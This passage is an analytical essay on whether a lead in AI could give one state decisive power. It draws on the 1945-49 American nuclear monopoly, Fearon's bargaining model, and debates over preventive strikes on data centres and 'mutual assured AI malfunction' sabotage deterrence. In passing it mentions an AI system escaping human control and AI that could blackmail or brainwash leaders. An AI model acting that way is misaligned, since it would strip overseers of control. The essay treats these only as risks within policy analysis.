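The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that technology spreads, since followers can copy what the leader had to discover. In its example, OpenAI's announcement of o1 made similar systems much easier to reproduce by showing that the model performed better when it did more computing on each answer. Rivals can also train their models on the output of any system the leader sells access to, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy. American companies would have strong reasons to sell, because the AI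 would be worth most when combined with workers and factories that are mostly abroad. An American system might tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories, leaving the robots in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks a single company is less likely to manage this than a country, but still finds the possibility "strikingly plausible".

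Espionage could erode a lead even if the leader sells nothing, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect it to make any advantage short-lived. It is unclear how easy spying would remain. In a LessWrong discussion of Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argued that leaks would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets. If so, the lead would be most secure when it was growing fastest.

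Physical production may slow the leader down even if it keeps its secrets. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even the best ideas still have to go through procurement, manufacturing and adoption. These delays give followers time to copy the leader, build defences or act against it. Fearon argued in 2025 that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them. The LessWrong commenter thought that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, but only if the others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong trade embargo.

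## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had atomic bombs. It tested the first in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The Soviet Union, which was already working on a bomb, tested one in August 1949. The American monopoly is the one modern case in which a single state held a new and possibly decisive weapon while a rival worked to catch up. The United States did not use those years to dominate the world or attack the Soviet Union, and for part of that time it offered to give up the weapon.

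### A small arsenal and a wrong forecast

The American government first published its early stockpile figures in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The Department of Energy's figures show that there were few bombs and that the stockpile grew slowly at first. Gartner's series in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* is higher but also shows slow early growth.

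| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Combined yield in megatons (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

According to official figures, the arsenal more than tripled in 1949, so the United States had most of its bombs only as the monopoly was ending. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says that even the bombs it had were hard to use at short notice because the armed forces had trouble assembling and delivering them.

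American forecasts of a Soviet bomb varied widely. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science policy, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said it would take twenty years. In Pincher, a war plan drafted in 1946, the military assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

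Groves based his forecast on the belief that the United States and its allies could buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that they controlled 97 per cent of world output. He treated this effort as a state secret, so few people could check his reasoning. Many officials also thought the Soviet Union was too poor and too damaged by the war to afford a bomb. But Zaidi and Dafoe report a rough calculation by the researcher Carl Shulman that Soviet national output in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

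The Soviet Union also had help. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at the Manhattan Project, passed it information. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had built the bomb, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Groves had supported publication because he thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets.

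### The Baruch Plan

The American offer grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote for the State Department. They assumed that inspections alone could not stop a state from building bombs in secret, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant with a military use. It would spread these plants across several countries so that no state would hold all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

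Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, turned the report into an official proposal. He presented it to the delegates on 14 June 1946 (Williams, 2005). His version left most mining and refining to private companies and added punishments for violators, which could include atomic attack. The original report had relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

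Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, put forward a plan that reversed the order of the main steps.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First major step | A survey of Soviet atomic resources | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At the end, after other states have revealed and begun to hand over their facilities | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
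| Control of materials and plants | The Authority runs dangerous activities, and licenses or inspects the rest | States keep them, and a UN committee checks compliance |
| Punishment of violators | Swift international punishment | Whatever each state's own laws provide |
| Security Council veto | Does not apply to atomic matters | Applies |

The order of the steps mattered because neither side could trust the other to complete them. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would first reveal its uranium deposits and the state of its research. The United States would still have its bombs, could keep making more, and could abandon the process once it had this information. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected at the time that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of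 its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. The inspectors' findings could also have served as a target list for an attack on the Soviet programme.

Gromyko's plan shifted the risk to the United States, which would have had to destroy its atomic bombs, its only counterweight to the much larger Soviet army, within three months and then trust the Soviet Union not to build its own in secret. If the United States suspected cheating, the Soviet Union could veto any response by the Security Council.

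This is an example of Fearon's commitment problem. His remedy, transferring power in small steps, was hard to apply because the Soviet Union could not take back the results of a survey and had no bombs to dismantle as the Americans dismantled theirs. The two sides also could not easily agree on how much inspection was enough. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States the information it needed without seeming to Soviet leaders like a mortal danger.

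Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the Security Council veto. His critics, including Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann, pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could threaten it with war without the Council's approval, and they had no other serious sanction. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to stop it.

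Better diplomacy would probably not have produced an agreement. Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Baruch and his colleagues thought they had already offered as much as was safe, and they preferred no deal to offering more because they expected the United States to dominate in atomic weapons for decades. If they had known the monopoly would last only three more years, they would have had more reason to compromise. Both sides were optimistic about their prospects in an arms race, so they expected to do well without an agreement.

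Zaidi and Dafoe list rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces among the unlikely conditions under which international control might have worked. Such equality would have made an even exchange easier to find. The monopoly gave the United States more to offer than anyone else, but it also made a balanced sequence of concessions harder to design. Later agreements were narrower. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 when Britain and the Soviet Union also had bombs, had far weaker powers than Baruch's Authority. The blogger Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that limited, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology.

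### The case for striking first

Some Americans, including the air force generals Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. According to a member of one of his audiences, he also argued for a nuclear attack while the Soviet Union had no bomb, because a later war would be infinitely worse. In 1949, after negotiations over the Baruch Plan failed, the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the Soviet Union would either accept the plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

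The idea also reached the White House. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a December 1947 report by the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini. The board concluded that only offensive measures would generally work as a defence against atomic attack, and that the United States should redefine aggression so that it could strike first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked these passages for Truman, told him the decision was political, and did not argue against the proposal. Truman did not adopt it. He wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

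Historians disagree about how much support preventive war had. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Gentile quotes, recalled a "very small but earnest minority" in favour of it. The historian Marc Trachtenberg acknowledged that his research had changed his mind, and he came to believe that the impulse was much stronger than many scholars had realised. In a discussion of his work by Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), Richard Betts replied that Trachtenberg made too little of the difference between preventive war and pre-emptive war, in which a state attacks an enemy that is about to attack it. That difference affects how to read the Bikini report, because the board wanted to forestall a surprise attack, a more limited aim than stopping the Soviet Union from ever having the bomb.

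The American government had several reasons not to attack the Soviet Union. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home, and many officials thought that striking first was against American principles. It was also unclear whether an attack would work, because the Soviet atomic facilities were scattered and American planners did not know where many of their targets were. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. It concluded that the attacks would not break the Soviet public's will to fight and might strengthen it.

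Meanwhile the Soviet army could overrun much of Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that a general war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens, hundreds of thousands or even millions of people in allied countries, and tens of thousands of American troops. Soviet forces would probably have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year.

The first Soviet nuclear test came 49 months after the first American one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model helps explain why such a long lead was not decisive: the United States' attack time was too long. Even though the Soviet Union had no bomb to retaliate with, the United States did not build enough bombs, or learn enough about its targets, in those 49 months to be confident of disarming its rival.

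American leaders also thought they had plenty of time. Officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1956 had little reason to hurry into a preventive war. They knew so little about the Soviet programme, and were so confident, that many opposed even setting up a system to detect Soviet tests. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that credible intelligence about Soviet progress might have turned opinion towards war. Not knowing how quickly Soviet strength was growing therefore seems to have helped keep the peace, even though Fearon showed that ignorance of a rival's strength can prevent a bargain.

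Public support for preventive war did not grow much until 1950, after the first Soviet test. That August, the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The air force removed General Orvil Anderson as head of its war college after he recommended a preventive attack in an interview. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) argued that the American advantage would never again be so large, and that the Soviet Union might soon have a couple of hundred bombs, enough to destroy the centres of American industry. The United States was still superior after the Soviet test ended its monopoly, but the test showed everyone that this superiority was temporary.

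### What the monopoly won

American leaders expected the bomb to give them more power in negotiations. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, at first hoped to trade atomic information for a freer political system inside the Soviet Union. By September 1945 he had accepted that Stalin would never agree. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, began as a hawk but moved towards international control when he found that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets.

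The territorial settlement largely followed the positions of the armies. *Making Grand Strategy* (Trachtenberg 1999) dates the crucial decisions to the Potsdam Conference of July 1945. Byrnes understood that the Soviet Union meant to dominate the parts of Europe that its troops occupied, and the United States was not going to fight over them. But it would keep the Soviets out of western Europe, and it soon applied the same policy to Japan, Turkey and Iran.

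The monopoly therefore did not push the Soviet Union out of eastern Europe. Whether it kept the Soviets out of western Europe is less clear. The United States had sent most of its troops home and relied on atomic bombs to make up for the smaller army. But the US military believed the Soviets wanted to avoid a war, and Trachtenberg doubts they would have risked one to spread communism westward.

The bargaining model suggests why the United States gained so little from its nuclear monopoly. The United States could destroy Soviet cities, and the Soviet Union could occupy the countries that the United States most wanted to protect. Because war would have been so damaging to both sides, the bargaining range was wide and included the existing division of Europe, so neither side could credibly threaten to fight for a better division. Betts thought that this kind of reasoning underrates ideology,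 and that West Berlin's isolated position was bound to cause crises even if both sides accepted the division.

American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* argues that Truman did not foresee how strongly Stalin would react to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan, which Stalin saw as a move against the Soviet Union. The Soviet bomb project accelerated afterwards.

The most ambitious plan to turn military superiority into concessions came after the monopoly had ended. NSC-68, a government strategy paper of April 1950, called for a build-up so large that the Soviet Union would have to retreat without a war. Trachtenberg explains that rearmament took two years to change the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. By the end of 1954 the Eisenhower administration had settled for defending the existing lines.

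### How far the comparison with AI holds

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. A historian they cite speculates, for example, that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. The peaceful outcome is therefore weaker evidence than people's reasons for acting as they did, and some of those reasons would not apply to AI.

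One difference is that outsiders can detect a nuclear test, whereas an AI developer can train a much more capable system without any such public sign. The Soviet test gave a clear date for the end of the American monopoly. AI research is more open than nuclear research was, and rivals can study any system that the leader sells, but they may know much less about what it has not released. Two governments could then disagree about whether a lead is growing, shrinking or already gone, which could produce false alarms as easily as the complacency of the 1940s. They may also have to negotiate before anything like Hiroshima has shown them the danger.

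An AI lead could also grow much faster. American bomb production depended on ore, factories and skilled workers, and bombs do not help to build more bombs. Automated research might turn an AI lead of months into a larger advantage than the United States had from its four-year lead. Beyond a certain number, additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value. TIME wrote in August 1945 that 500 bombs would be as decisive as 50,000. A state with a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, is fairly safe even if its rival has many more weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop adding to a state's power. A follower in AI might therefore never be able to stop worrying about the gap, and would have more to fear from falling behind than the Soviet Union did.

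A modern Baruch Plan would be harder to carry out because private companies develop most advanced AI. Truman could offer to hand over the bombs because his government owned them and the factories that made them. A government that promised to restrict AI would have to control firms whose income depends on it, when the technology is already in use throughout the economy, and persuade other states that it was doing so. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report relied on the hope that engineers could make nuclear fuel that would work in a power station but not in a bomb. This proved mistaken, and separating peaceful from military uses looks harder still for AI, since the same model can serve a business or an army. Current proposals for joint AI projects also face this problem. Entering the field also costs less than it did for nuclear weapons, so an agreement between two governments would leave out more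 potential rivals.

It is less clear whether an AI advantage would be easier to use. A threat to destroy cities is too extreme for most disputes. AI could give a government milder options, such as disabling a rival's networks or outcompeting its industries, and the government might be more willing to carry out these threats because doing so would do it less harm. But a state that led in AI today would face rivals that already have nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1946. Unless AI could reliably disable those weapons, the leading state would have to be more careful than the United States was then. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed that dominance was achievable or safe.

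## Attacking or sabotaging a rival before it pulls ahead

A state launches a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later. The Americans who wanted to bomb the Soviet Union in the 1940s hoped to preserve a lead, but a state that is already behind can also fear becoming weaker. If a rival seems about to build AI that would let it dictate terms to everyone else, the best time to stop it is before the system works. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

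As before any war, some lasting settlement would be better for both sides than fighting. But it would have to hold after the balance of power changed, when the stronger side would have good reason to ask for more.

### Why the rising side cannot buy peace

In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize in each of infinitely many periods. The rising state, A, makes a demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war controls the whole prize from then on.

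Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each period and both sides discount the future by a factor of 0.9 per period. Next period's prize is then worth 0.9 today, the one after that is worth 0.81, and the prizes from all periods, including this one, are worth 10 in total. A war would cause B a one-time loss of 2. B has a 0.5 probability of winning if it fights today, but only 0.3 from next period on.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. If it waits, a war will be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. A knows this, so from then on it will leave B just enough to keep it from fighting, which is 0.1 of the prize per period, or 1 in total. The most A can offer B today is the entire prize for this one period. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to B. This is less than 3, so B attacks.

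Fighting leaves both sides worse off than a lasting deal would. If war lowers A's payoff by 2 as well, A can also expect only 3 from fighting. Permanently giving B 0.35 of the prize would be worth 3.5 to B and 6.5 to A. But once B's chance of winning had fallen to 0.3, A could cut B's share to 0.1, and B would still have no reason to fight. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe a promise of 0.35.

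Both sides judge the situation correctly. They agree exactly on who is stronger and by how much, and each knows that the other would like to avoid a war. B fights because of the peace terms it would have to accept later, even though it does not fear an attack by A. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that dominated the supply of oil would have had great bargaining power over a country that depended on it.

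B, the declining side, has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight next period over any worsening of its terms, A could not exploit its new strength and B would not need to attack today. Clifton thought AI might make binding commitments possible, and these could help keep the peace if either the declining side or the rising side made them.

Germany faced something like B's choice in 1914, when its leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war. The model is probably more realistic as an account of how an expected shift in power makes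 every other crisis more dangerous.

### One step or four

B's chance of winning could instead fall by the same total amount in four steps of 0.05. At each step, B would compare war now with the best peace it can count on, which is the whole prize today plus 0.9 times what a war would be worth to B one period later.

| Change in B's chance of winning | Value of war now | Best credible peace | B's choice |
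|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.30 in one step | 3.00 | 1.90 | War |
| 0.50 to 0.45 | 3.00 | 3.25 | Peace |
| 0.45 to 0.40 | 2.50 | 2.80 | Peace |
| 0.40 to 0.35 | 2.00 | 2.35 | Peace |
| 0.35 to 0.30 | 1.50 | 1.90 | Peace |

To keep B from fighting during the transition, A only has to leave it 0.75 of the prize in the first period, then 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. After that, B gets 0.10 per period permanently, the same as if it had accepted the sudden fall. A gradual transition therefore preserves peace but does not improve B's eventual position. B's only gain is that A has to keep making concessions for as long as B can still do harm.

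If B starts with a 0.5 chance of winning, it will tolerate a fall of up to about 0.078 in one period. Fearon's general condition for war is δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>, where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, *c*<sub>B</sub> is the cost of war to B, and δ is the discount factor. In the one-step case, the left side is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.13 and the right side is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so B fights. With a first step of 0.05, the left side is slightly below zero, so the condition is not met.

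Whether a shift counts as sudden depends on the length of a period, which we can think of as the time the two sides need to agree on new terms and carry them out. A ten-year shift is gradual for governments that can renegotiate every year, but a six-month takeoff could fit within a single period for the same governments, even if AI researchers regard it as continuous. Faster diplomacy and slower technology would both help, because each spreads the shift over more periods.

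The illustration also assumes that A, once stronger, will leave B only barely better off than if it fought. Powell uses a stricter test. He asks whether bargaining would fail even if the rising side gave away everything except what it could get by fighting, and finds that it would if the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. If war again costs each side 2, A's chance of winning would have to jump from 0.5 to about 0.98 before B was certain to attack under this test. A jump of that size is close to a decisive strategic advantage. For smaller jumps, B's decision depends heavily on how it expects A to behave afterwards, so the leader's promises have some value if B has a reason to believe them.

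Smooth progress in AI could still shift power abruptly. In Powell's model of bargaining over strategic territory, most small concessions barely change each side's chance of winning a war, but handing over a mountain pass changes it sharply. Similarly, an AI system that slowly gets better at tracking submarines might make little difference while half of an enemy's submarines can still hide, but a very large difference once none can.

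War can also start without a shift in power. Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival forever would cost more than it expects to lose by fighting to eliminate the threat. A race that forced two governments to keep spending a growing share of their income on chips and power stations could put one of them in this position, even if they remained evenly matched.

### Whether AI could cancel nuclear retaliation

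B attacks in the illustration partly because its losses from war are only 2. If they were more than 4, B would accept even the sudden fall to 0.3, because attacking would be worth less than the 1 it could get by taking the whole prize today and expecting nothing afterwards. A state's losses from nuclear retaliation would be much larger than that relative to almost any prize. This is the main reason to doubt that one nuclear power would start a war over another's AI programme.

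But B may fear losing nuclear deterrence itself. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) gives this as perhaps the clearest motive for an attack. A superintelligent system that could neutralise a state's nuclear weapons would take away what has kept that state safe. According to LawAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has written about the race to superintelligence, claims that such a system could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones, though LawAI was unsure whether he was right. The researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the stakes of the whole AI competition depend on whether nuclear deterrence survives. If it does, even a state far ahead in AI will have limited power over its nuclear-armed rivals.

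In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence will survive AI. He thinks people misunderstand nuclear weapons, which matter less for their destructive power than because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has far more warheads, soldiers and wealth, but it has not been able to stop North Korea's nuclear programme. Fearon expects that a country made several times richer by AI would be no more able to seize territory from a nuclear-armed rival.

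He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the winner is often the side that cares more about the outcome. In the bargaining model, an advantage in AI would then move the settlement less than an equal advantage in tanks did before 1945.

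To escape this situation, a state would need to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build an almost perfect defence. Fearon doubts that AI could make either possible. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse the operation under real conditions. He cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be computationally intractable, and that the defender can make the problem harder with decoys.

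The defender could also isolate its nuclear command system more rigorously from outside networks and send orders using random code tables printed on paper. Its submarines could move to large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, where anti-submarine forces could not follow them. If missile defences became very good, a state could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into the enemy's country along existing drug routes. Fearon seems to doubt that AI could detect all the smuggling. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

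Fearon does allow exceptions. He has no countermeasure to suggest if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems then. He also objects that such debates usually let people credit AI with any power the laws of physics permit. On that assumption, every defence fails and the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. Rendall and colleagues mention the opposite worry, that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

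His argument gives the leader a stronger reason not to attack than it gives the follower to stay calm. A leader would need to be nearly certain that a disarming strike would work, because a few surviving warheads could destroy its cities. But the follower has reason to worry if it sees even a one in ten chance that it will soon be defenceless. Rendall and colleagues write that fears of a first strike, even unjustified ones, could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

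Countermeasures also take time and carry risks. Fearon says that how fast a state adopts them depends on its politics and organisations, and that arms racing to restore a weakened deterrent would be costly and risky. Rendall and colleagues worry that weaker states losing ground might let AI make launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A slow transition gives states time to hide and harden their forces, but a sudden one might leave them to choose between attacking and trusting that their existing forces are good enough.

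### Reasons to attack and reasons to hold back

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered three scenarios in which pressure for preventive war might build as states approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They judged the probability of war to be low, but thought a state was more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

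The shifting-power model offers one possible reason for this difference. Suppose war costs the attacker 5. A monopolist whose chance of winning is about to fall from 0.9 to 0.5 can expect 4 from fighting now, but only 1 from the best credible peace, so it attacks. A state whose chance is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 can expect nothing from fighting now, so it accepts the peace. Both would lose the same amount of power, but the monopolist would fight from a much stronger position. A monopolist may still hold back, as the United States did in the 1940s, especially if it expects its lead to last.

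Other writers see more danger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two causes of war to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mainly because of the commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that authors differ dramatically on how likely preventive conflict is.

Much of this disagreement is about what leaders will believe. Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers who have never seen superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, and so will not start a war over it. The same complacency could stop them from noticing that their own AI was escaping human control. The newsletter Import AI argued from Burdette and Demelash's work that if leaders who believe in powerful AI are more likely to attack, then people who explain the technology to governments may be making war more likely.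 Import AI accepted that keeping governments uninformed sounds crazy, but did not think this settled the matter.

This source of safety could also disappear suddenly. Leaders who don't believe in superintelligence will not prepare for it, negotiate about it or build defences. If a striking demonstration then changes their minds, they will suddenly expect a large shift in power, even if the technology has improved steadily for years. In the model, B reacts to the fall in power that it expects, so a late change of mind can be as dangerous as a sudden technical jump.

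Rendall and colleagues also doubt that an attack would succeed. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a programme. Bombing data centres would be more reliable, but the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. A data centre that trains a dangerous system may look the same as one that runs office software, so an attacker might have no visible proof of the threat, unlike a state that bombs a missile base.

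Against this, they point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI had clearly begun to improve itself very quickly. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that an attacker might expect the war to stay limited, whether it used cyber operations, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones. It also argues that the case for racing could provoke an attack. Those who want their country to build superintelligence first usually say that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage. If the rival's government believes this too, it has a reason to attack before the project is finished.

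Taiwan adds to the risk of war because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already a source of tension between China and the United States. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into a war. Taiwan resembles the strategic territory in Fearon's and Powell's models because control of it would affect the balance of power in AI. Even a government that would never start a war over data centres could therefore have another reason to fight over Taiwan. As in 1914, fear of decline might lead to war by making leaders less willing to back down in a dispute about something else.

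In a crisis like that, the two governments might disagree about who was ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often misleading. One side's networks might also already be compromised without its knowledge. Both governments could therefore expect to win, which would add an information problem to the commitment problem.

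Strategists have started to discuss such attacks openly. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, calls on the American government to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations or military strikes, including strikes on Chinese data centres, could stop China from reaching AGI first. Stokes wants American agencies to work out which facilities they would attack, with what weapons, and how great the risk of a general war would be. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it reckless to strike data centres over how China might use them in the future.

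On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further harm. Brookings concludes that data centres are expensive to hide and often easy to damage. But Iran was responding to an American military operation, not trying to stop anyone from building a more powerful AI system. The attack shows that such strikes are physically possible, but it provides little evidence about whether a nuclear power would start a war by attacking a data centre.

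### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that the threat of attack can be a source of stability. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, states don't make aggressive bids to dominate the world through AI because they know their rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

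Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. A state could escalate from covertly spoiling the training of a rival's system to cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres. They think the arrangement could be stable if states maintained it by telling each other clearly how they would escalate, building AI facilities far from cities, and allowing one another some view of what goes on inside them. They treat deterrence as one part of a wider strategy, in which states also keep dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists and strengthen their own economies and armed forces.

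MAIM is meant to address the commitment problem. A cannot convince B that it will not exploit a decisive advantage, but B may be able to stop A from gaining one. In the illustration, B chooses between a war worth 3 and a peace worth at most 1.9. If B can keep the balance at 0.5 through sabotage, it can expect a peace worth at least 3. A would rather not waste money on a project that B will wreck, so in the best case A does not start the project and B has no need to sabotage it.

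Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a state that launches an attack loses its cities, a punishment so terrible and so hard to avoid that the threat has never had to be carried out with precision. Under MAIM, a state that reaches for dominance loses some machines and some time, which makes the threat easier to carry out but also easier to defy. A state might risk a few data centres for a five per cent chance of escaping sabotage, but it would not risk its cities on those odds.

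MAIM attracted criticism almost immediately. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed it for the research organisation RAND. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote about the changes it would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney thought that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. Rendall and colleagues cite Abecassis, Rehman and colleagues, and MAIM's inventors for the range of views on whether cyberattacks would be enough. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a nuclear power would fight over a rival's apparently harmless activity, and cite Wildeford and Delaney on this point. The dispute is about whether rivals can see a bid for dominance, whether they can stop it, whether everyone knows what would provoke them, and whether any conflict would stay small.

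### What MAIM needs in order to work

Governments can already make informed estimates of how much computing power a rival has. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, explains that the most advanced chips come from a few firms and that large data centres need visible construction and a great deal of electricity. But a rival may rent computing power abroad, and outsiders can't easily tell what a data centre is being used for. Better algorithms also let a developer achieve more with the same chips, and satellite images can't reveal such improvements.

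Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer this difficulty by asking for transparency inside data centres. Brundage describes how that might work. Chips could securely confirm certain facts about the systems they run, and states could account for the use of all but a small amount of their computing power. These measures require the consent of the observed state, which has less reason to agree if its rivals have announced that they will use what they learn to choose targets. The Baruch Plan ran into the same problem. MAIM is supposed to work without trust, but it would work much better with an inspection agreement, which requires some trust.

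Even a visible project may be hard to stop. Damaging a data centre does not erase what researchers have learned, and a government that expects sabotage can keep copies of its systems elsewhere, spread its chips over many sites or put them underground. MAIM's proposal to build data centres away from cities would reduce deaths from an attack, and so make the threat more believable, but it would leave states' most valuable facilities exposed. A government that fears sabotage would rather protect them, which would also make them harder to monitor.

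Sabotage that only slows a project may still be useful if it turns one jump in power into several smaller ones. In the illustration, a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 leads to war if it happens in one step but not in four. Delay would also give the follower time to catch up, protect its nuclear forces or negotiate. But the follower would have to repeat the sabotage whenever the leader recovered, and each attack would risk retaliation.

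It is also unclear what would count as a bid for dominance. Companies train larger systems every year for commercial reasons, and the same system may improve search engines, design weapons and speed up AI research. In a slow transition, a leader could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a crisis. In a very fast one, the threshold might be obvious, but rivals could have only days to notice that someone had crossed it, agree on what that meant and act. MAIM seems best suited to a transition between these extremes, where progress is fast enough to alarm governments but slow enough for them to respond.

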